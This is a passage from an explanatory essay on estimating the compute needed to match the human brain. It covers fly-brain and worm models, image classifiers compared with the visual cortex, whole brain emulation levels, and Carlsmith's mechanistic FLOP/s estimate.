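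The model's wrong predictions mostly came from things it leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real brain, inhibition can silence an active neuron and let others fire. The model also omits neuromodulators, direct electrical connections between neurons, cell shape and the animal's internal state. Hungry flies extend the proboscis to sugar, but the model can't represent hunger.

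Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be right, and prefer to compare broad differences between conditions. This is a much looser tolerance than the retina models had to meet.

One second of simulated time takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. A rough operation count for updating all the neurons, at 10 FLOP per neuron per step and 10,000 steps a second, is about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron needs about twice as much.

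A single task would need even less. In the model, only 455 neurons respond to sugar input at 200 spikes a second. The rest stay silent, so someone interested only in how sugar activates MN9 could delete them with almost no change in the result, reducing the number of neurons by a factor of about 280.

### Giving the fly a body

Shiu and colleagues' model simulates a fly's brain but not its body. Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a company that connected the model to a simulated fly body, NeuroMechFly v2. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints the announcement in which the company says the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result of the screen of 106 neuron types, in which the only behaviour was one movement of the proboscis. It doesn't measure how accurately the embodied fly walks, grooms or chooses what to do.

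The connectome also covers the brain but not the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because its sensory inputs and motor outputs are both in the mapped tissue, while many other behaviours depend on neurons that extend beyond it. The embodied fly therefore needs a separate controller to turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and a sophisticated one could produce lifelike walking from very crude commands. A good test would be to shuffle the brain's connections, as the team did in 2024, and see which of the embodied fly's behaviours disappear.

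Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. An emulation can still be inaccurate, so they treat faithfulness as a separate measurement. They report that fly models reproduce known circuit dynamics, but that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation and that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. Shiu co-wrote the report, so it isn't an independent assessment of the fly model.

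A model can include every neuron in a nervous system and still leave out much of what neurons do, so two short summaries of the field can sound contradictory and both be true. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that researchers can now simulate entire small nervous systems, while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says that no existing model has all the components an emulation needs, such as changes in wiring caused by activity.

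### Activity, tasks or the whole animal

The three best-described models have very different specifications. The FLOP/s figures below are the rough calculations above, and cover only the neurons.

| Model | Inputs | Outputs | Standard of success | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab circuit (Prinz and colleagues) | None | Timing of bursts in three neurons | 15 features within the range of 99 lobsters | About 10⁷ FLOP/s |
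| Worm (OpenWorm) | The conditions a worm meets | Movement and internal activity | Match across many conditions and timescales, not yet achieved | About 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, possibly far more with extra features |
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | Artificial spikes in chosen sensory neurons | Which neurons fire, especially motor neurons | Agreement with experiments, 91% of 164 predictions | About 10¹⁰ FLOP/s; 5 minutes per simulated second on one thread |

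One possible standard is to match neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standardised benchmarks of this type, in which a model must predict future activity from past recordings and the wiring diagram. Such a test can have an exact error tolerance, but it can only cover activity that researchers have recorded. No experiment has captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Good predictions of activity also wouldn't show that the model could control a body.

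Matching behaviour in set tasks is easier to check, and can take very little compute if the tasks are narrow. But narrow tests can miss failures. Someone who tested the crawling network only on forward movement would never find out that it can't reverse.

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) propose a much broader standard, the *embodied Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The embodied version compares how artificial systems and animals interact with the world, with a different test for each species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The systems would also have to handle new situations and keep learning throughout their lives.

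Unlike OpenWorm's standard, the test doesn't require the system's internals to resemble a brain, so the artificial squirrel could pass with far more or far less compute than a model of a squirrel's brain would need.

The test isn't yet fully specified. Someone still has to decide which trees the squirrel must cross, how often it may fall, and how long it may take to learn. Zador and colleagues call for standardised sets of tests for each species, which would settle some of these questions. They also expect compute to be one of the greatest technical challenges, but mainly for training and evaluating many artificial animals over many generations. In 2022, training one large network to control one simulated body, as opposed to running it, could take days on specialised hardware.

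They suggest starting with simpler animals, including worms and flies, and working up to rodents and primates. For the worm, such a test would at least replace Larson's 50% with a list of behaviours that a model either performs or doesn't.

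## Visual cortex and image-recognition models

The optic nerve carries the retina's output to the brain, where the *visual cortex*, a group of regions at the back, does much of the further processing. Artificial neural networks can now do one visual task, identifying what a photograph shows, about as well as people can, so the visual cortex is another candidate for the functional method.

However, a network can match a person at recognising images without coming close to doing what the visual cortex does, so these are different specifications.

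### The compute for an image classifier

The usual test of image recognition is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known version, a network sorts each photograph into one of 1,000 categories. Carlsmith cites a result in which one person made five guesses for each of 1,500 test images and included the right label 94.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, an early network, scored 93.2% on the same images.

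This is close to a complete specification. The inputs are photographs like those in the test, the output is a label, and about one label in twenty can be wrong. At ten pictures a second, EfficientNet-B2, the classifier Carlsmith compared with the retina models, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. ResNet-152 needs about ten times as much, and neither figure depends on facts about brains.

To get from a classifier to a brain, the functional method treats the classifier as doing the job of some part of the visual cortex. The calculation is a division:

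whole-brain compute = classifier's compute ÷ share of the brain's work that the classifier does

That share depends on how much of the brain is visual cortex, and on how much of the visual cortex the classifier could stand in for. Anatomists can measure the size of the visual cortex, although someone has to choose between counting neurons, synapses or mass, as with the retina. How much of it to credit to the classifier is a judgement, and it makes an enormous difference. Starting from 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and counting by neurons gives:

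| Share of the brain credited to the classifier | Equivalent number of neurons | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

Carlsmith takes estimates of this type as weak evidence that his preferred range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low. This fits the table, where the total exceeds 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if classifying images takes the work of fewer than 10,000 neurons, about as many as in one cortical column (a small group of neighbouring neurons). It would be surprising if recognising a thousand kinds of object took so little of the cortex.

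Dario Amodei suggested comparing the classifier with *V1*, the primary visual cortex, which handles early visual processing. Carlsmith calls this choice conservative. Comparing the classifier with a smaller region makes the whole-brain estimate larger, so it is less likely to be too low.

### What else the visual cortex does

Carlsmith still gives these estimates less weight than the mechanistic method, mainly because the visual cortex clearly does a lot besides classifying images. In mice, the same V1 neurons respond both to pictures and to the animal's own movements. Their response to the same picture also changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. V1 can fill in the missing parts of an interrupted motion, which simple classifiers don't do. Its neurons also keep learning, while a typical classifier's weights are fixed after training.

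Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted rejected the idea that each part of the brain has one specialised job. If they are right, there may be no specific fraction of the visual cortex that does image classification, just as no specific fraction of a microprocessor plays *Donkey Kong*.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), Storrs, a vision researcher at Justus Liebig University, says that labelling the main object in a picture uses very little of what human vision can do. Human vision represents the world as a three-dimensional space we can move through, full of objects with orientations, materials and possible uses. She guesses that object recognition builds on that representation, so a network that did everything human vision does would need to be more powerful than a classifier.

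She also thinks it is more or less impossible to say how many categories people can recognise. Someone who has seen tens of thousands of chairs can tell at a glance that each one is a chair, but can also see many differences between it and other chairs. Until someone decides what counts as a category, the number is undefined and further experiments on human vision won't supply it.

Storrs still thought it possible to estimate the compute for the functionally necessary processing in V1 alone to within a couple of orders of magnitude. She pointed out that some of the richness of human vision is an illusion, since we don't see crisply or in colour at the edges of the visual field.

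### How well networks predict neurons

A classifier would be a more convincing substitute for part of the visual cortex if it also processed images in a similar way. Researchers test this by showing the same images to a network and a monkey, and looking for a weighted sum of the network's units that predicts how each of the monkey's neurons responds.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to categorise objects explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in neurons' responses in the *inferotemporal cortex* (IT), a late stage of visual processing, and 51.7% in V4, an earlier one. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used a classifier to explain 51.6% in V1. A network they trained directly on the neurons' responses explained slightly less, 49.8%. Another team used a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire faster than they do naturally.

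Explainable variance is only the part of the variation in a neuron's spiking that the picture could explain. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 V1 neurons and kept only the 166 in which this part was more than 15% of the variance. It averaged about 28% in those 166, so a model that captures 51.6% of it accounts for roughly 14% of the total variation in their activity.

Konrad Kording, who helped run the microprocessor experiment, told Carlsmith that a model can also explain variance for trivial reasons. For example, one simple observation about a computer might account for half of the variance in its transistors' activity.

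### More accurate, but a worse fit

For years, networks that were better at classifying images were also better at predicting neurons. If that had continued, forecasters could have expected the two specifications to converge. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the trend has reversed on three sets of data:

| Data | What they compared | Where the trend turned |
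|---|---|---|
| IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark | The network's predictions and the neurons' responses to new images | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet, with about half of the neural variance explained |
| IT recordings from monkeys looking at different points in natural images | The network's predictions and the neurons' responses across each image | TResNet, a faster version of a standard network |
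| Maps of the parts of an image that people find useful for recognising it | The human maps and maps of the pixels that most affect the network's decision | A ResNet50 trained to resist misleading images, with about 50% of the variance explained |

For the monkeys that looked at natural images, the team tested hundreds of networks from a public library. They measured each network's accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels when a picture contains several objects, and compared it with the scores of five people. 111 networks, or 30%, were in the human range, and four were above it. One of these four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a less accurate network from 2019.

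The human maps came from ClickMe, a game in which players highlight the parts of a picture that would help a virtual student recognise the object. As networks became more accurate, they relied more on other features, such as background textures and watermarks. These features can help identify objects in internet photographs but are of little use to a monkey.

The team also looked for features of the networks that correlated with a good fit to the neurons. Up to the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data fitted better. Beyond it, neither the number of parameters, the number of layers, the type of network nor any other design choice explained the differences in fit.

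This comparison uses networks that engineers built for other purposes and that differ in many ways, so it can't establish what caused the decline. In a more direct test, Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, and these networks predicted IT significantly better. So the poorer fit doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of using neural networks.

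The same team, however, cites repeated findings that more accurate networks make recognition decisions more like people's, and even make more similar mistakes. A forecaster who compared only these decisions could therefore conclude that networks were becoming more like the visual system when their fit to its neurons was actually getting worse.

### One brain against another

It is hard to judge whether explaining half of the variance is poor without knowing how well one monkey's neurons predict another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes making that comparison the standard. To pass the test, a model must match both a brain's behaviour and its internal activity at least as closely as another brain does.

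For internal activity, the test works as follows:

1. Researchers record the responses of several animals to the same stimuli, and the responses of the model's units.
2. They choose a measure of distance between two sets of responses, such as how badly one predicts the other.
3. They calculate the distance between every pair of animals, and between the model and each animal.
4. They use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution.

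The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Noise makes every score look worse than it should, so Feather and colleagues correct for it. For a measure based on correlation, the corrected score is

*r* ÷ √(*a* × *b*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and a neuron's recorded responses. *a* is the reliability of the predictions, measured as the correlation between predictions fitted to two separate halves of the trials, and *b* is the correlation between the neuron's own responses in those halves. If *r* is 0.50, *a* is 0.81 and *b* is 0.64, the corrected score is 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.69. If recorded responses from other monkeys predict that neuron with a corrected score of 0.70, the model predicts it about as well as another monkey does, though both are far from perfect.

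A model can easily pass the statistical test when there are few animals. With three monkeys and a symmetric measure, there are only three distances between monkeys and three between the model and a monkey. Even if all of the model's distances are larger, a two-sided rank-sum test gives a *p*-value of 0.1, which would not reject the model at the usual threshold of 0.05. A bad model would then have to be rejected under the requirement that its distances not be systematically larger, and someone has to decide how much larger they must be to violate that requirement.

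Several models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals in IT recordings from roughly the first 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. Results are similar for the mouse visual cortex. Models still fall well short in a part of the monkey's frontal cortex, and in human hearing and language.

This view of the networks is more favourable than the one in the study by Linsley and colleagues, though it is based partly on the same IT recordings. Feather and colleagues think those recordings are nearly used up as a test, and that researchers should move on to harder ones. A nearly used-up test could explain why scores stopped rising, but not why they fell. Feather and colleagues do not dispute the fall, and they cite an earlier paper by Linsley's team as evidence that researchers have not simply been tuning their networks to raise these scores.

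### Individual variation as an error tolerance

Using differences between individuals as the tolerance is usually looser than using trial-to-trial variability, as was done for the retina. The looser tolerance is reasonable because monkeys whose brains differ this much can all see. The tolerance in the lobster study was similar, since any circuit within two standard deviations of the average animal was acceptable.

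But two differences of the same size can have different consequences. Two monkeys may use different neurons to detect the same predator, while a model that differs from each monkey by as much as they differ from each other could fail to detect it. This is one reason to require the model to match behaviour as well.

The tolerance also depends on how much data the researchers have. With few neurons or few pictures, two animals can look less alike than they are, which makes the test too lenient. Feather and colleagues suggest checking whether the agreement between animals keeps rising as researchers collect more data. If the agreement levels off, the remaining difference is probably real.

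When individuals really differ a lot, a model that resembles their average can agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. Storrs similarly says that a model of "the brain" can only be a model of the average brain. Feather and colleagues mention a stricter version of the test, in which several copies of a model would have to vary among themselves as much as individual animals do.

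Whether a model is "brain-like" is undefined until someone chooses a measure of distance, after which an experiment can test it. Linear regression can combine a model's units in any proportions to predict a neuron, while other measures require single units to correspond to single neurons. According to Storrs, some researchers think a network is a poor model of the visual system if its units need to be recombined. Others reply that two people's neurons don't match one-to-one either. Feather and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user and accept that each measure creates a different test.

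### Harder tests leave fewer candidates

Rosa Cao, whose objection to brain estimates opened this subject, has worked with Yamins on how to compare models with brains. Feather and colleagues draw on Cao and Yamins's *contravariance principle*, which suggests that the right model may be easier to identify when the experimental setting is more complex. Similarly, testing all four rows of the XOR table rules out the wire that always carries 0.

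Cao and Yamins also co-wrote a study that uses how one animal's neurons map onto another's to guide comparisons between models and brains. Feather and colleagues cite it when they advise using the strictest type of mapping that suits the scientific question. A claim that a model shares a mechanism with the brain is therefore more convincing if the model has passed varied tests under a strict mapping.

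This fits well with what Cao told Carlsmith, since a wider range of inputs and a tighter tolerance rule out more models of a brain. Linsley and colleagues found that better performance on ImageNet did not bring networks closer to the brain, but this doesn't count against the principle, because a higher score on the same photographs isn't a wider range of inputs. They propose training networks in changing, interactive environments that are more like an animal's experience.

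### Does a forecaster need the neurons to match?

A forecaster who wants to know when AI will match people at a visual task can ignore how well a model fits neural data. If a classifier labels photographs as well as a person does, its compute is sufficient for that task, even if it relies on watermarks. Requiring a model to resemble a brain could exclude the systems that interest forecasters most. Feather and colleagues note that a model with superhuman performance is easy to tell apart from a person, so it would fail the behavioural half of their test.

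The forecaster then has a compute figure for one task but can't scale it up to the whole brain. The functional method needs a network that does the same job as a particular part of the brain, and no part of visual cortex has the job of producing labels. Each part receives signals from some neurons and sends signals to others. Although this activity is internal to the animal, it is the region's output, just as spikes in the optic nerve are the retina's output. A classifier that matches people's labels but not the activity in IT has therefore not been shown to do IT's job, so dividing its compute by IT's share of the brain doesn't give an estimate for the whole brain.

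A better neural fit might not require more compute. Among the most accurate networks, those with more parameters or layers were no better at predicting IT. We are less certain how much compute the rest of the visual cortex's work would take, such as building up the three-dimensional scene that Storrs describes, and we can infer very little about that from a classifier's compute.

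## The whole brain at different levels of detail

Modeling the whole brain, unlike scaling up from the retina or the visual cortex, doesn't require knowing what each region does, because a close enough copy of every cell and connection should do it anyway. Researchers still have to decide how detailed the copy should be, and that decision can change the compute estimate by a factor of 10²⁸.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

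*Whole brain emulation* means scanning a particular brain in detail and building software that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) works out what this would take and lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala. The coarsest level represents the brain as high-level modules, like a program from classic AI, and the finest includes quantum interactions in and between molecules. The table gives the paper's compute figures for five of the levels.

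| Level | What the model adds to the levels above | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes, and the changing states of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 6. Metabolome | Ion channels and currents (from level 5), and concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Protein concentrations and gene expression (from level 7), and how proteins fit together | 10²⁷ |
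| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of molecules | 10⁴³ |

The compute for a level is the number of parts, times the FLOP needed to update each part, times the number of updates a second. A finer level has more parts and usually needs more frequent updates, because small things change faster. Carlsmith considers the figures very rough. He points out that multiplying 10¹⁵ parts by 10 FLOP per part and 1,000 updates a second for a spiking network gives 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. A tenfold error matters little compared with the gaps between the rows.

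Simulating the brain in finer detail takes far more compute but requires less understanding of how the brain works. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can write down what a brain region computes. The microprocessor simulation involved the same trade-off, since a program that copied every transistor could play *Donkey Kong* without a description of the chip's instructions.

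Other estimates also vary with the level of detail. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2012 for a very detailed brain simulation, and about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s in 2018 for a real-time molecular one. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating single molecules is more than 10¹³ times higher than his second figure, so even the word "molecular" doesn't fully specify a simulation.

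### Where the detail can stop

Whole brain emulation is practical only if a modeller can ignore everything below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition *scale separation*. Two scales are separate if a modeller can predict what happens on the larger one without tracking the smaller one. Computers have this property because their logic operations don't depend on the details of the electric currents. But nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without simulating the small-scale motion too.

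In the brain, the cut-off might come at the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the chemistry. Or it might come lower, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which is some evidence against a very high cut-off.

Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation as an assumption and say that emulation is infeasible without it. Cao doubts a similar claim because she thinks the brain, unlike a chip, exploits its own biochemistry. If she is right, the computer is a misleading example.

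The level of detail needed may also depend on which output matters. An emulator of an old computer can do the old machine's arithmetic directly on the host computer's processor, but it may have to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Whether a given level is detailed enough is therefore undefined until someone chooses the behaviour to reproduce. After that, it is a question of fact, though perhaps a very hard one.

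### What counts as a successful emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible successes in a hierarchy. It begins with a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, which are milestones on the way to an emulation. The higher criteria are:

- A *functional* emulation produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness.
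- A *species-generic* emulation produces the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn.
- An *individual* emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills.
- A *social role-fit* emulation can fill a particular social role, for example by performing all the tasks of a normal human job.
- A *mind* emulation has the same kind of subjective experience as the original, and a *personal identity* emulation counts as a continuation of the same person.

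They mostly set aside the last two bullets as poorly understood and hard to test. This leaves out the ability to do a job, the criterion closest to what AI forecasters want to know. However, a species-generic emulation could presumably learn to do a job.

In an informal poll at the workshop, participants roughly agreed that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s on the figures above. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Carlsmith warns of strong selection effects, since people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not representative of neuroscientists.

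The participants may not all have used the same criterion. Fiala thought capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and fully capturing the contribution of ion channels and other chemistry would probably take level 6 or finer. Others thought individual properties would require level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can leave out. The first working emulation could therefore use far more compute than the minimum.

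The criteria also need an error tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a strict definition in which a model receives the same inputs as the original and its state must stay within a fixed distance of the original's. A model of a chaotic system can't meet this definition for long, because any initial difference keeps growing, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. More compute would not help if the scan contained any error.

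They suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then differ from the original brain about as much as noise might have changed what that brain did. This standard is principled, but as with the retina models, errors smaller than the noise could still add up to different behaviour if they all go in the same direction.

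Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) identified the 2008 roadmap as the last known comprehensive evaluation of whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues have since reviewed the field.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith estimates the compute for a model that performs tasks as well as a typical brain, rather than one that copies a particular person's brain, and he ignores consciousness and identity. This lets him leave out much of the biology. A process inside a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model needs to reproduce only the signals. His mechanistic estimate adds up the compute for ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and every other kind of signal.

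Ordinary signalling starts with spikes arriving at synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike a second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low estimates of firing rates are based largely on the brain's limited energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use rates of 1 to 10, but recordings may over-represent the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 10¹⁸.

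The figure of 1 FLOP applies if an arriving spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. The figure of 100 FLOP would cover a synapse whose effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds and leave some room for unknown complications. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for such a synapse.

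The result spans four orders of magnitude. One comes from uncertainty in the number of synapses and one from uncertainty in the firing rate, and better measurements could narrow both. The other two come from the compute per spike, which depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour the model has to reproduce.

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron spikes. For 10¹¹ neurons, this takes from 10¹³ FLOP/s with the simplest unit to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

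### Learning and other signals

Some tasks, such as tying shoelaces, need little learning once a person knows how to do them. But the brain can also learn new tasks, so an estimate of the compute needed for everything it can do must include learning.

Some of the physical changes are too rare to add much. An adult human brain seems to gain at most a few hundred neurons a day, and in adult mice only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Changes in synaptic strength are much more common, and Carlsmith compares several models of how they might work:

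| Learning model | How it works | Rough compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | Changes a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
| First-order gradient descent | Adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces error | About twice a network that doesn't learn |
| Benna–Fusi model | Gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds | 2 to 30 times a model with one variable per synapse |
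| Second-order gradient descent | Also uses how quickly that direction changes | Far more, growing steeply with the size of the network |

He had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses second-order methods. For the other methods, he thinks 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike is enough, which adds at most another 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, which would take more compute because the brain has many more channels than synapses.

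Carlsmith expects the remaining kinds of signal, even if they matter, to take little compute compared with spikes. A neuron may have to spike several hundred times to release one packet of a *neuropeptide*, a larger signalling molecule that diffuses between cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The electric fields around active cells shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts below its threshold for spiking.

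Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss. Eliasmith said a model can treat one as a connection that updates at every time step. If each step lasts a millisecond and each ordinary synapse gets one spike a second, these connections would take most of the compute unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as minor, which is a fairly weak reason.

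Adding the ranges for signalling, firing decisions and learning would give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith rounds this to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because he considers the extra precision misleading. He says he did not reach the three ranges independently. He began with 1 FLOP per spike and then checked how much an allowance of 10 or 100 times more would cover, so the agreement between the ranges is not evidence that the total is right.

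### Spikes or time steps

The calculation for synapses assumes that a model does no work at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, the count becomes:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 steps a second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ synapse updates a second

This is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of arriving spikes. At 1 FLOP per update, the low end of the compute estimate is at the top of Carlsmith's range, and at 100 FLOP per update the estimate is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

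If nothing happens at a synapse between spikes, a program can skip it during that time without changing the output, so the lower count is enough. The program can often do the same when a synapse's effect fades in a regular way. It can store the time of the last spike and calculate the fading when the next one arrives, or it can keep a single fading total for the whole neuron, as the fly brain model does. In a large simulation of the cortex, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived.

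Skipping is harder if a synapse's behaviour depends on what is happening around it, as it does at synapses with NMDA receptors. We do not know how often the brain's tasks depend on such interactions, but experiments could help to find out.

The number of operations also depends on the type of machine. Much existing hardware multiplies by zero the same way it multiplies by any other number, so it would do the extra operations even where they have no effect. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain. That is reasonable when estimating what would suffice in principle, but someone planning to use an existing chip would need the higher count.

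### How confident is the estimate?

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a computer to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are subjective probabilities, and they are consistent with an almost 50% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little.

He finds the reasons to expect a lower figure somewhat stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one. One reason to expect a lower figure comes from applying his method to a V100 graphics chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in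 the same way, although nobody knows by how much.

The activity of different neurons may also be partly redundant. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe evidence that about ten variables can approximate the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons. A program that tracked only those variables might need far less compute, though it could miss rare but important signals.

The compute needed may also depend on which tasks count. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but a few people live without one. Some of them reportedly have only mild intellectual problems, though their movement can suffer. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum in his estimate because he wants to cover every task, including neurosurgery and calligraphy. A forecaster interested only in written work might leave it out, but that would probably lower the estimate by much less than 80%, since the cerebellum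 makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy.

The experts he consulted did not agree with each other:

- Anthony Zador thought that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing.
- Stephen Larson thought it unlikely that such simplified models would be enough, given his experience with the worm.
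- Eric Jonas said that dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than a model that just adds up a neuron's inputs.
- Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many common simplifications lack a solid scientific basis.

These disagreements arise partly because some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any detail can be left out. There is little evidence either way, so both groups tend to keep their initial views. Several experts told Carlsmith that such views, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition a researcher trained in. He also suspects that the way he found his interviewees favoured people who expect low figures.

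### Four meanings of "equivalent"

None of these numbers is meant to be *the* FLOP/s of the brain. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of that phrase into four groups, each with its own problem.

| Meaning | What the number would measure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | The FLOP/s required to do what the brain does, by any method | Studying an existing system shows what is enough, not the least that would do |
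| Brain-likeness | The FLOP/s required to do it in a way that resembles the brain's | Nothing singles out one degree of resemblance |
| Findability | The FLOP/s required by a system that some training process or engineering effort could produce | Someone has to say which processes and efforts count |
| Computer analogies | The FLOP/s of a computer that is like the brain in some other respect | The analogy turns into task performance or brain-likeness, or raises new questions |

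The minimum compute needed to match human task performance is defined once someone specifies the tasks, but it is unknown. Even for most logic circuits, let alone for brains, no one can rule out a program that does the same job with less compute.

Requiring an AI to be brain-like doesn't define how much compute it needs, because the brain can be matched at different levels of detail. Each of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels is in effect a different requirement, and their compute figures range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³. If the requirement were loosened until it excluded almost nothing, the number would just be the compute needed for task performance.

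For forecasting, it is more useful to count only programs that people could find. Suppose some program could do everything a person does with 10¹² FLOP/s, but no feasible search would discover it for a thousand years. It would count towards the minimum compute for task performance but be useless for predicting AI. To exclude it, the forecaster has to say how long a search may take and which methods it may use.

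AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing capacity by analogy with computers. It estimated that the brain sends signals across 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. A small number of computers had roughly 600 FLOP/s of computing capacity for each connection crossed per second. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be comparable to a computer with about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the brain need not have the same ratio, because engineers chose it to suit the programs those computers run.

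### A budget large enough for anything

Carlsmith avoids having to choose by asking only for a number of FLOP/s that is enough for any task the brain can perform. The number doesn't have to be the smallest that is enough, or let one system match the best physicist and the best novelist at once.

The reasoning behind this is sound, and it can be stated exactly. Let *C*(*S*) be the minimum compute for a specification *S* on some type of machine. Suppose that every system that meets a fine specification *S* also meets a coarser one, *T*. The cheapest system that meets *S* is then one of the systems that meet *T*, so:

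*C*(*T*) ≤ *C*(*S*)

Four NAND gates reproduce all four rows of the XOR truth table, so four gates are also enough for anyone who needs only three rows. Similarly, a compute budget large enough for a model that matches the brain in everything it does would be enough regardless of which of those tasks matter and how many mistakes are acceptable. A forecaster with such a budget would not need to settle those questions.

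This answers much of Cao's objection, but the budget covers only what the brain itself can do. If an employer wants a translator that makes a tenth as many mistakes as any person, or one that answers a thousand times faster, a budget large enough for a brain might be too small.

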